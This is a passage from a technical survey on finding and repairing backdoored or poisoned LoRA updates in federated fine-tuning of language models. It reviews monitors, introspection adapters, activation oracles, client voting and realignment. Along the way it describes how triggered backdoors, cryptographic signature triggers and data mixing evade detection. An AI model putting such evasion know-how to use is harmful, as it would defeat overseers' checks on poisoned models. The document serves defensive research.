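The monitor was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model, each trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with false alarms below 1%. It flagged only 67% in the ninth, probably because the trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in ordinary chats. On five of the models, the monitor caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. BEAT, an existing detector that doesn't use the model's internals, caught 0.3% to 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

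Three other models had been trained to forget a subject, a process called unlearning. On these models, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten subject. This test required it to detect a whole subject instead of a fixed phrase, and detecting hate speech would require the same.

The conversations that activate a direction most strongly can reveal the topic, which a flag alone doesn't. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million public chats through each of three released models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring chats in at most ten words. The summaries pointed to mathematics, emojis, Chinese political content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers confirmed some of these in the models' behaviour. For example, Qwen used emojis in 50% of suitable answers,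 compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

The paper examined only a selection of the summaries by hand, so the results don't give a rate of correct topics. About half to two thirds of the summaries contained the word "multilingual", which wouldn't help a server much. The method can also miss a subject in the training data. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data sampled, yet none of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics. The paper argues that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

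Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the method can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations the model processes. These conversations need no labels, which makes the limit less restrictive. A million unlabelled chats would contain about 1,400 examples of hate and toxicity at the rate that Yu and colleagues found in WildChat. The server could therefore find hate speech without writing a prompt about it. A much rarer topic, such as abuse aimed at one profession in one language, might not occur often enough to fill a list of ten.

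The server should decompose the product $BA$ rather than inspect $A$ and $B$ separately, because different pairs can represent the same update. For example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves the product unchanged, and *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) describes many other such pairs. *W2T* (2026) therefore puts each adapter into a standard form before predicting its attributes from its weights alone.

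### Training a model to describe the change

Instead of matching directions to text, a server could train the model to say what it has learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model on known topics and then trained one extra LoRA adapter that works with all of them. When they add this adapter to a fine-tuned copy and ask what topic it was trained on, the copy should name the topic. If copy $M_i$ has the correct answer $y_i$ to question $q_i$, the extra adapter $R$ minimises

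$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \log P_{M_i \oplus R}\big(y_{i,t} \mid q_i, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the adapter to the copy, and $t$ runs over the tokens of the answer.

Goel and colleagues trained their method on 4,660 copies of a model and tested it on 100 more with new topics. Each copy mentioned its topic, such as American basketball, only after a trigger containing a secret three-digit code. A judge scored how close each answer was to the real topic on a scale from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the copy directly and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The method also worked when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in training (4.66), and on adapters of higher rank.

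These results are encouraging for triggered behaviour, but the adapter never recovered the trigger itself in 100 attempts on each of five models. It also worked only for the kind of change it had trained on. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 1.22 on the hidden topics. An adapter trained on favourite topics might do no better on removed refusals.

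In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training. Some of their copies downplayed fire risks, some had backdoors and some always recommended the cheapest house. They also trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter named the planted behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their own best tool.

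A test on hidden harmful compliance is closer to the running example. Nine models answered harmful requests only when the requests were in a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues had another model turn the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. The reports described the loss of refusals but didn't mention the cipher. The models had lost refusals in general, so the test doesn't show whether an adapter would report a loss of refusals on hate speech alone.

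Training hundreds of copies takes a lot of compute, but in federated fine-tuning every client builds on the same frozen weights, so the server could train the adapter once and use it in every round. False reports are the more serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues say that their adapter often produces reports of behaviours from its training set when the model has none of them, especially on the original model. A server that used the adapter after every round would have to check many falsely reported topics with ordinary prompts.

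The models in these studies were deliberately trained to behave as they did. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, examined 213 public fine-tuned models. Many had been trained for unrelated tasks, so they resemble the model of a careless client. The researchers measured how each model's answers to harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, including hate. They then trained an adapter to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The table shows the percentage of correct reports, with the score for always giving the most common training answer in brackets.

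| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 72.6 (64.6) | 60.6 (53.7) |
| Familiar models, new categories | 66.9 (43.7) | 61.2 (45.0) |
| New models, new categories | 56.3 (48.4) | 51.9 (51.0) |

The last row applies to an uncovered topic, and there the adapter barely beat a constant answer on Gemma. The question also includes the category's name, so this version can't discover a topic nobody has listed. Hate was a familiar category, so the first row is a better guide for the running example, but the improvement there was only seven or eight points.

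### Asking about activations

Another kind of model answers questions about activations instead of weights. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this on about a million examples. They mark places for the activations in a question, then add each activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that place:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

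The scaling gives every inserted vector the same relative strength, so the oracle can also read the difference between two models' activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models, based on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that gave bad financial, medical or sports advice. The average grade was about 2 out of 5, enough to name the subject of the bad advice. This matched Minder and colleagues' method and was slightly better than using chat alone. The oracle's training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, so the server would need no examples of earlier attacks.

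Activation oracles are often wrong, and they aren't trained to indicate uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) suggests that reliable confidence scores would let an auditor discard weak answers, but notes that an oracle could still give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers have also built oracles that read raw weights, but *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports success only in simulating small transformers, which is far from naming a topic in a chat model.

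### How mixing weakens the trace

Most of the fine-tuned models above learned only one thing, but a malicious client can mix its topic with ordinary data, and merging adds what other clients trained. Minder and colleagues tested the effect of mixing by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one part web text to ten parts documents weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace disappeared at that ratio, although the model also learned the false fact less well. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was at most 2 on all three models they tested.

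The agents may still have found the subject, since naming it earned a grade of 2. The training data for Karvonen and colleagues' bad-advice models was also 50% ordinary chat, and the average grade there was about 2. In another test, they examined 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word from training data that was 90% general chat. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. But that test used prompts that asked about the secret, and a server without a topic can't do that.

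In the running example, only one client in ten has data on hate speech, so the share of ordinary data is also about 90%. Shenoy and colleagues included similar proportions in their training set, where some copies had the planted behaviour in only 6% to 15% of their examples. But mixing data in one training run differs from merging ten separate adapters, and none of these studies tested merging across clients.

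A small calculation suggests how much merging could matter. As in the earlier Krum example, each honest client's own change has length 1, the saboteur's has length 0.5, and all the parts are at right angles. Suppose that the part common to all ten clients also has length 1, and that the activations change in the same proportions. The cosine between the saboteur's own difference and the hate-speech direction is then

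$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.45$$

After averaging, the hate-speech part has length 0.05 and each honest subject has length 0.1, so the cosine falls to

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{1^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.05$$

If the server can see each client's adapter separately, it can do better than either figure. Subtracting the average of the other nine clients' differences from the saboteur's removes the part they share and raises the cosine to about 0.83. The server would do this for every client and get ten candidate topics.

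The model would be honest on nine of those ten subjects, and the trace doesn't show on which one it misbehaves. The server would still have to test each subject with prompts, but testing ten is much easier than testing everything a model might be asked about.

Decomposing the weights may handle merging better, because it can keep the clients' changes separate. If the changes are at right angles in both their inputs and their outputs, each one remains a separate singular vector, and the saboteur's is weaker than the others. In *FedMomentum* (2026), the server already performs such a decomposition when it merges adapters, so this would take little extra work. The server puts the strongest parts into the next adapter, while the clients merge a weaker, residual set into the frozen model. To find a small change, the server would need to inspect that residual set too. But real changes overlap,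 so a single vector could combine hate speech with several of the honest clients' subjects.

How fast the trace fades in later rounds is unknown. Minder and colleagues could still read a narrow trace when they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its general chat training, but the narrow training had come last. In a federation, nine clients keep training on other subjects afterwards. Al Mamun and colleagues' cricket experiment showed that the behaviour can outlast a good deal of such training. Honest training might still remove the trace, because a constant bias towards hate speech would make predictions about letters and contracts worse. Examining each adapter before merging avoids this uncertainty.

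No work from 2026 seems to have used these methods to identify topics from clients' updates. The closest studies of federated learning, by Tao et al., Ma et al. and Li et al., only classify updates or clients as suspicious or acceptable.

### When the server sees only the sum

Reading a client's topic from its adapter would also reveal the topics of honest clients. The altered models in Minder and colleagues' work produced text similar to their fine-tuning data, so a server using the method on a pharmaceutical firm's adapter might learn what the firm is working on. Secure aggregation is meant to prevent such inspection.

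In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients hold the values 2, 5 and −1. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 8, and the second and third share 17. They send

$$2 + 40 + 8 = 50, \qquad 5 - 40 + 17 = -18, \qquad -1 - 8 - 17 = -26$$

The server adds these up and gets 6, the correct total, but the separate messages don't reveal the clients' values. Real protocols do this for every parameter, with random numbers from a very large range. Homomorphic encryption instead lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) lists heavy computation as a drawback of one such method.

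With LoRA, clients can mask $A$ and $B$ separately, but the resulting averages don't give the server the exact sum of the products $B_kA_k$. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) gets the exact sum by stacking the clients' matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}B_1 & \cdots & B_K\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\ \vdots\\ A_K\end{pmatrix} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} B_kA_k$$

It calls this step secure aggregation, but stacking alone hides nothing, because every client's matrices are still there in the stack.

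Under real secure aggregation, the server can apply all the methods in this section to the merged model, but it can't subtract one client's change from another's. In the calculation above, it would get the cosine of 0.05 instead of 0.83. It might recover some of the difference between clients if it draws different clients each round and knows who took part. With three clients per round, it could average the merged changes from the rounds client ten joined, then subtract the average of the merged changes from the rounds client ten missed. If each client's update stayed about the same from round to round, the result would be a third of the difference between client ten's update and the average of the other nine, plus noise from the random draws. But this would also reveal part of what honest clients use secure aggregation to hide.

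## What can the server do if its search finds nothing?

A server can run every search described so far and find nothing wrong, either because the model is sound or because the damage lies on a topic that none of the prompts reached. The server still has two options that don't require it to identify the topic. It can ask other clients to test the model, since some of them may hold the data it lacks, or it can fine-tune the merged model towards safe behaviour.

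### What a clean result rules out

If a model passes all $n$ prompts on a topic, the server can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is 14% for 20 prompts and 1% for 300. It doesn't apply to other topics, or to prompts on the same topic that contain a trigger.

Suppose the saboteur trains the model to write hate speech only when a request contains a certain three-word phrase. The server won't find the damage by sending ordinary hate-speech prompts or by guessing the phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word phrases, so a million prompts with 100 such phrases each would cover at most one in 10,000 of them.

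A clean result therefore lowers some risks much more than others. Suppose that before testing, the server puts the chances of plain damage and triggered damage at 5% each, and that its tests catch 95% of plain damage but no triggered damage. After a clean result, the chance of plain damage falls to 0.3%, but the chance of triggered damage rises slightly to 5.2%. *Ghost in the Cloud* reports that in geo-distributed training, where the participants' machines are in different places, checking outputs stops simple attacks but not all of them.

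### Triggers that nobody can find

In theory, an attacker can make a trigger impossible to find by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original. To find the trigger, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume no feasible computation can do. Comparing the altered model with the reference model wouldn't help, because the two agree on every input without a valid signature.

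That construction defeats testers who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data, for one simple family of models that learn from randomly chosen features. To plant it, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

These proofs don't closely match the running example. They concern classifiers, and the attacker either modifies the finished model or controls the randomness of its training. A client in a federation controls only one adapter, which the server averages with nine others, and an exact signature check might well not survive the averaging. The stronger result also doesn't cover the transformer networks behind chatbots. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a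 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights.

Kaneko proves a more encouraging result about attackers who can only choose how the training examples are labelled. Training on examples with and without the trigger produces a model that tells the two apart. A defender with as many labelled examples could use the same training procedure to learn to recognise the trigger. Poisoned labels therefore can't install a trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn from similar data.

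Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One trigger depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacked models recognised new cases with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Another trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy on this trigger, which is chance, although the attacked models had partly memorised their training examples.

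The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, but a server with a clean test result has none. Kaneko also tried to obtain them with Piccolo, an existing method of searching for text that makes the model give the attacker's response. When the trigger was a combination of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. But the search was given the exact response to look for, a fixed sentence. A server that doesn't know how its model misbehaves couldn't start this search. The proof also doesn't cover clients that write a trigger directly into their weights, which a client in a federation could attempt.

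### Letting other clients test

In the running example, one honest client might moderate a forum and hold exactly the hate-speech examples that the server lacks. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, proposed a way to use such data without moving it:

1. The server shuffles the clients' updates, divides them into groups and averages each group into a sub-model.
2. It sends each sub-model to $e$ randomly chosen clients, none of whom contributed to it.
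3. Each tester runs the sub-model on its own labelled data and reports, for each class of data, only whether the sub-model classifies it correctly. A yes or no prevents a malicious tester from boosting a bad sub-model with a huge score.
4. The server counts the testers who report a problem and reduces the sub-model's weight accordingly.
5. It averages the sub-models with their new weights.

If $r$ testers report a problem, the server multiplies the sub-model's weight by

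$$c = \max\!\left(0,\; v\left[1 - \frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right]\right)$$

where $v$ is the multiplier after a single report. Zhao and colleagues recommend $v = 0.5$. With three testers, one report halves the weight and two reports remove the sub-model. The formula would also give 0 for a sub-model with no reports, so it presumably applies only from the first report onwards.

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, had clients vote on the merged model instead:

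1. After merging, the server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model and a series of recently accepted ones.
2. Each client runs all these models on its own data and calculates how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next.
3. If the latest change looks unusual compared with the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the model.
4. The server discards the new model if at least $q$ clients vote against it, and otherwise keeps it.

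This works with secure aggregation because the clients see only merged models. However, the server can't tell from a rejection which client caused the problem, but a report on one of Zhao and colleagues' sub-models narrows it to a group.

Andreina and colleagues tested their method on two image tasks. In one, a malicious client taught the model to label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With 20 rounds of history and a quorum of five, the clients caught every attack in the main comparison and wrongly rejected at most 2.9% of good models. When the server tested the car-and-bird model alone, on its own small share of the data, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of good models. With only ten rounds of history, however, the method missed every attack on the other task, which used handwritten characters.

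None of the voting clients held examples of the attack, so they must have noticed side effects on other images. Voting could therefore help with a topic the server has no data on, but only if the attack also changes the model's behavior on other topics. In this case, the attacker replaced nearly the whole model in a single round by sending a greatly enlarged update, which is likely to disturb much else. The experiments on spread between topics showed that a language model can change on one subject and barely change on others. A slow attack could also escape notice, since each round's change would resemble the previous ones.

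Language models have no fixed classes, so clients would need another measure. They could give their own prompts to both the new model and the previous one and compare the answers. This should work best for induced refusals, because a law firm, for example, would notice if the model stopped answering its ordinary questions. It would work less well for harmful compliance, since few clients have prompts that make harmful requests.

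### When only a few clients hold the data

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the safety of their vote with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and three testers per sub-model. They put the probability that a sub-model with one poisoned update goes to one malicious tester at 0.12, and the probability that all three testers are malicious at 0.0003. They don't give the size of the sub-model in this example, but elsewhere they use ten updates. With that size, the chance that a sub-model contains exactly one poisoned update is

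$$\frac{\binom{10}{1}\binom{90}{9}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.408$$

The server then draws three testers from the other 90 clients, nine of whom are malicious. The chances of exactly one malicious tester and of three are

$$\frac{9\binom{81}{2}}{\binom{90}{3}} \approx 0.248, \qquad \frac{\binom{9}{3}}{\binom{90}{3}} \approx 0.0007$$

Multiplying each by 0.408 gives 0.10 and 0.0003, so the published 0.12 seems slightly too high. (The paper's full formula, which also counts sub-models with several poisoned updates, gives 0.16 and 0.0004.) These products include the chance that the sub-model is poisoned at all. For a sub-model that does contain one poisoned update, the figures are 0.25 and 0.0007, so malicious clients would still almost never control all three votes.

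The example assumes that every honest tester can recognise the damage. Suppose instead that only five clients hold data on the topic, and that all five are honest and did not contribute to the poisoned sub-model. The malicious testers don't report the damage, and the other honest testers see nothing unusual.

| Testers who report the problem | Weight kept | Chance if all clients hold data | Chance if five hold data |
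|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1% | 84.1% |
| One | 50% | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Two or three | 0% | 97.4% | 0.7% |

On average, the poisoned sub-model keeps about 1% of its weight when all clients hold data and 92% when only five do. The number of malicious clients is the same in both cases, but the vote is weaker in the second because most clients have no data to test with.

The quorum in BaFFLe has the same problem. Suppose five of 100 clients have data on the topic, and the server draws ten voters and requires five votes to reject a model. All five clients must then be among the ten voters, and the chance of that is about three in a million. Lowering the quorum to one raises the chance of a warning to 42% per round, but it also lets any malicious voter block a good model. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one will be among the voters in 67% of rounds.

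Zhao and colleagues deal with data that differs between clients by having each client tell the server which classes it has enough examples of. The server then sends sub-models to suitable testers. If it could find the five clients with hate-speech data this way, all three testers would report the problem and the server would discard the sub-model every time. But the server has to know which topics to ask about, or let clients name their own. Malicious clients can also claim to have the data. If the nine malicious clients who didn't contribute to the sub-model all do this, the server draws three testers from a pool of 14, and the chance of at least two honest reports falls from 100% to 27%.

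### False reports and privacy

Malicious testers can also report problems that don't exist. In the example with 100 clients, a sub-model without poisoned updates would have one malicious tester 27% of the time and two or three about 3% of the time. If these testers all lied, the server would halve or discard about 30% of its good sub-models. The server would get honest warnings from the five clients with data for only 16% of poisoned sub-models, so a single warning would be very weak evidence of poisoning.

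With a language model, the server could require any client that votes against the merged model to send a prompt on which it fails. The server would then run that prompt on both the merged model and the reference model. A false report would usually fail this check. A true report would also give the server a prompt on the corrupted topic, which it previously lacked and could use to write more. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Andreina and colleagues tested this, and the server might still be unable to judge an answer about, say, a hospital's own dosage rules.

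The prompt could expose private data, though a client could write a new one instead of copying a real message. Even a list of the topics in a client's data may reveal something about its business. Each sub-model averages only a few clients' updates, so a tester may learn more about those clients from it than from the merged model. Zhao and colleagues therefore add random noise to the sub-models, following the principle of differential privacy, to limit how much the results can reveal about whether any one client took part. On their image task, moderate noise didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Larger groups would hide individual clients better but would also dilute a poisoned update, making it harder to detect.

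### Repairing the model without a diagnosis

If testing fails, the server can try to repair the merged model anyway. Ye and colleagues did this after the last round of training:

1. The server has a language model write questions that a malicious user might ask to get dangerous information, along with ordinary questions on everyday subjects.
2. The language model answers the ordinary questions as usual. For the harmful ones, it also receives a reminder that the question is dangerous and an instruction to answer safely.
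3. The server fine-tunes the merged adapter on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps.

The examples can come from a separate language model or from the merged model itself. The researchers also tried using an existing dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers to AdvBench's harmful requests that MD-Judge rated safe. The honest clients' data comes first in each heading.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
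|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 43.3 |
| Attacked, no repair | 26.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Repaired, existing dataset | 44.2 | 17.5 | 34.3 | 13.3 |
| Repaired, separate model | 84.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 72.5 |
| Repaired, merged model's own examples | 72.9 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 62.1 |

The abstract gives the largest improvement as 69 points, though the third column shows one of nearly 72. Helpfulness on MT-Bench's ten-point scale fell by at most 0.27 points with examples from a separate model and by up to 0.41 points with the merged model's own examples.

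The repaired models were often much safer than unattacked models. Repair with a separate model's examples also raised the safety of an unattacked WildChat model from 43.3% to 74.6%. Ye and colleagues started from a version of Llama2 without safety training, so part of the improvement probably comes from teaching the model refusals it had never learned properly. A server that starts with a well-aligned chat model may gain less.

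### Topics missing from the repair data

Ye and colleagues report no results by topic, so they don't show whether the repair works on a topic missing from the generated examples. In their experiments, the clients' attack weakened refusals in general, and general refusal training restored them. In the running example, however, the model has lost its refusals only on hate speech. A prompt that asks for questions about "dangerous information" may produce many examples about weapons and hacking but few requests to insult an ethnic group.

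The repair might spread to other topics, since in experiments by Joad and colleagues, strengthening the internal direction for one kind of refusal raised refusals of other kinds. But if the saboteur's training included refusals on weapons and fraud, the model already refuses those prompts. Training it on more examples of the same kind would then produce little error, and so would do little to change its behaviour on hate speech.

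The server can improve its chances by writing repair examples for every category on a broad list, so that it doesn't need to know which category was damaged. Twenty examples for each of AIR-Bench's 45 mid-level categories would come to 900, about as many as in the existing method. This still leaves out harms that nobody has listed, and it may leave out the particular group or language the saboteur chose.

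Induced refusals are harder to repair this way because the harmful half of the data teaches the model to refuse more. The ordinary questions might help if some of them concern the target, such as lawyers. Otherwise they mostly teach the model to answer questions it already answers. Al Mamun and colleagues' cricket experiment shows that unrelated training can gradually reduce induced refusals, but it took 150 passes through 1,000 examples. If Ye and colleagues used their usual batches of 16 examples, their 500 steps amount to eight passes. A more suitable repair would use harmless questions about many occupations, parties and hobbies, with answers from the reference model.

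Triggered behaviour may also survive, since examples without the trigger don't directly train against it. Kaneko cites work by Hubinger and colleagues on backdoors that persisted through safety training, but also theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them. Only returning to a copy from before the damage began is certain to repair every topic, but the server would have to guess how far back to go.

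### What realignment can cost

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six fine-tuning methods, using each one both to misalign models and to realign them. Four methods, including LoRA, train the model to imitate chosen answers. The other two, DPO and ORPO, use pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The quantity that DPO minimises can be written as

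$$\ln\!\left[1 + \left(\frac{\rho_{\text{worse}}}{\rho_{\text{better}}}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

where each $\rho$ is the probability that the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability before this training began, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one, so the model doesn't have to copy either answer word for word.

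DPO was the best method for realignment overall, but not for models that LoRA or its compressed version, QLoRA, had misaligned. This exception matters here because clients usually train LoRA adapters. DPO also noticeably reduced Llama-3.1-8B's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense, although Gemma-2-9B's scores stayed stable. Other methods could also lower scores. In one case, realignment with LoRA reduced Llama's average score from 77.5 to 55.8. The researchers attribute this drop to damage to the model's ability to follow instructions, which had earlier caused it to answer in the wrong format.

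Safety in each category after realignment depended mainly on the data, and much less on the method or the base model. A set of 950 examples in 19 categories worked better than a set of 500 in ten. Zhang and colleagues credit both the larger size and the wider coverage, but the experiment can't separate their effects. They also didn't test damaging a single topic and leaving it out of the repair data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a repair will reach topics its examples don't cover.

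Repairing a model that isn't misaligned can make it less safe. Gemma resisted most attempts to misalign it, and trying to repair the largely unharmed models with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. A server that repairs its model as a precaution should therefore compare safety before and after, and keep the original if safety drops.

The timing of the repair also matters. Zhang and colleagues alternated misalignment and realignment of Llama for five rounds with ORPO. The model became modestly less useful, and both the repairs and the attacks became less effective. This favours repairing once before release over repairing after every round of merging, but their setup differs from a federation in which nine honest clients also keep training. A single repair before release also means that clients work with the damaged model until then.

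A repair can make later searches harder by removing clues. Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing a little ordinary chat into the training data removed most general misalignment but barely changed the bad advice itself. A repair might similarly remove the side effects on fraud or weapons and leave the hate speech. The server should therefore keep an unrepaired copy to search for clues. Before releasing the repaired model, it should also ask clients to test that model on their own topics.
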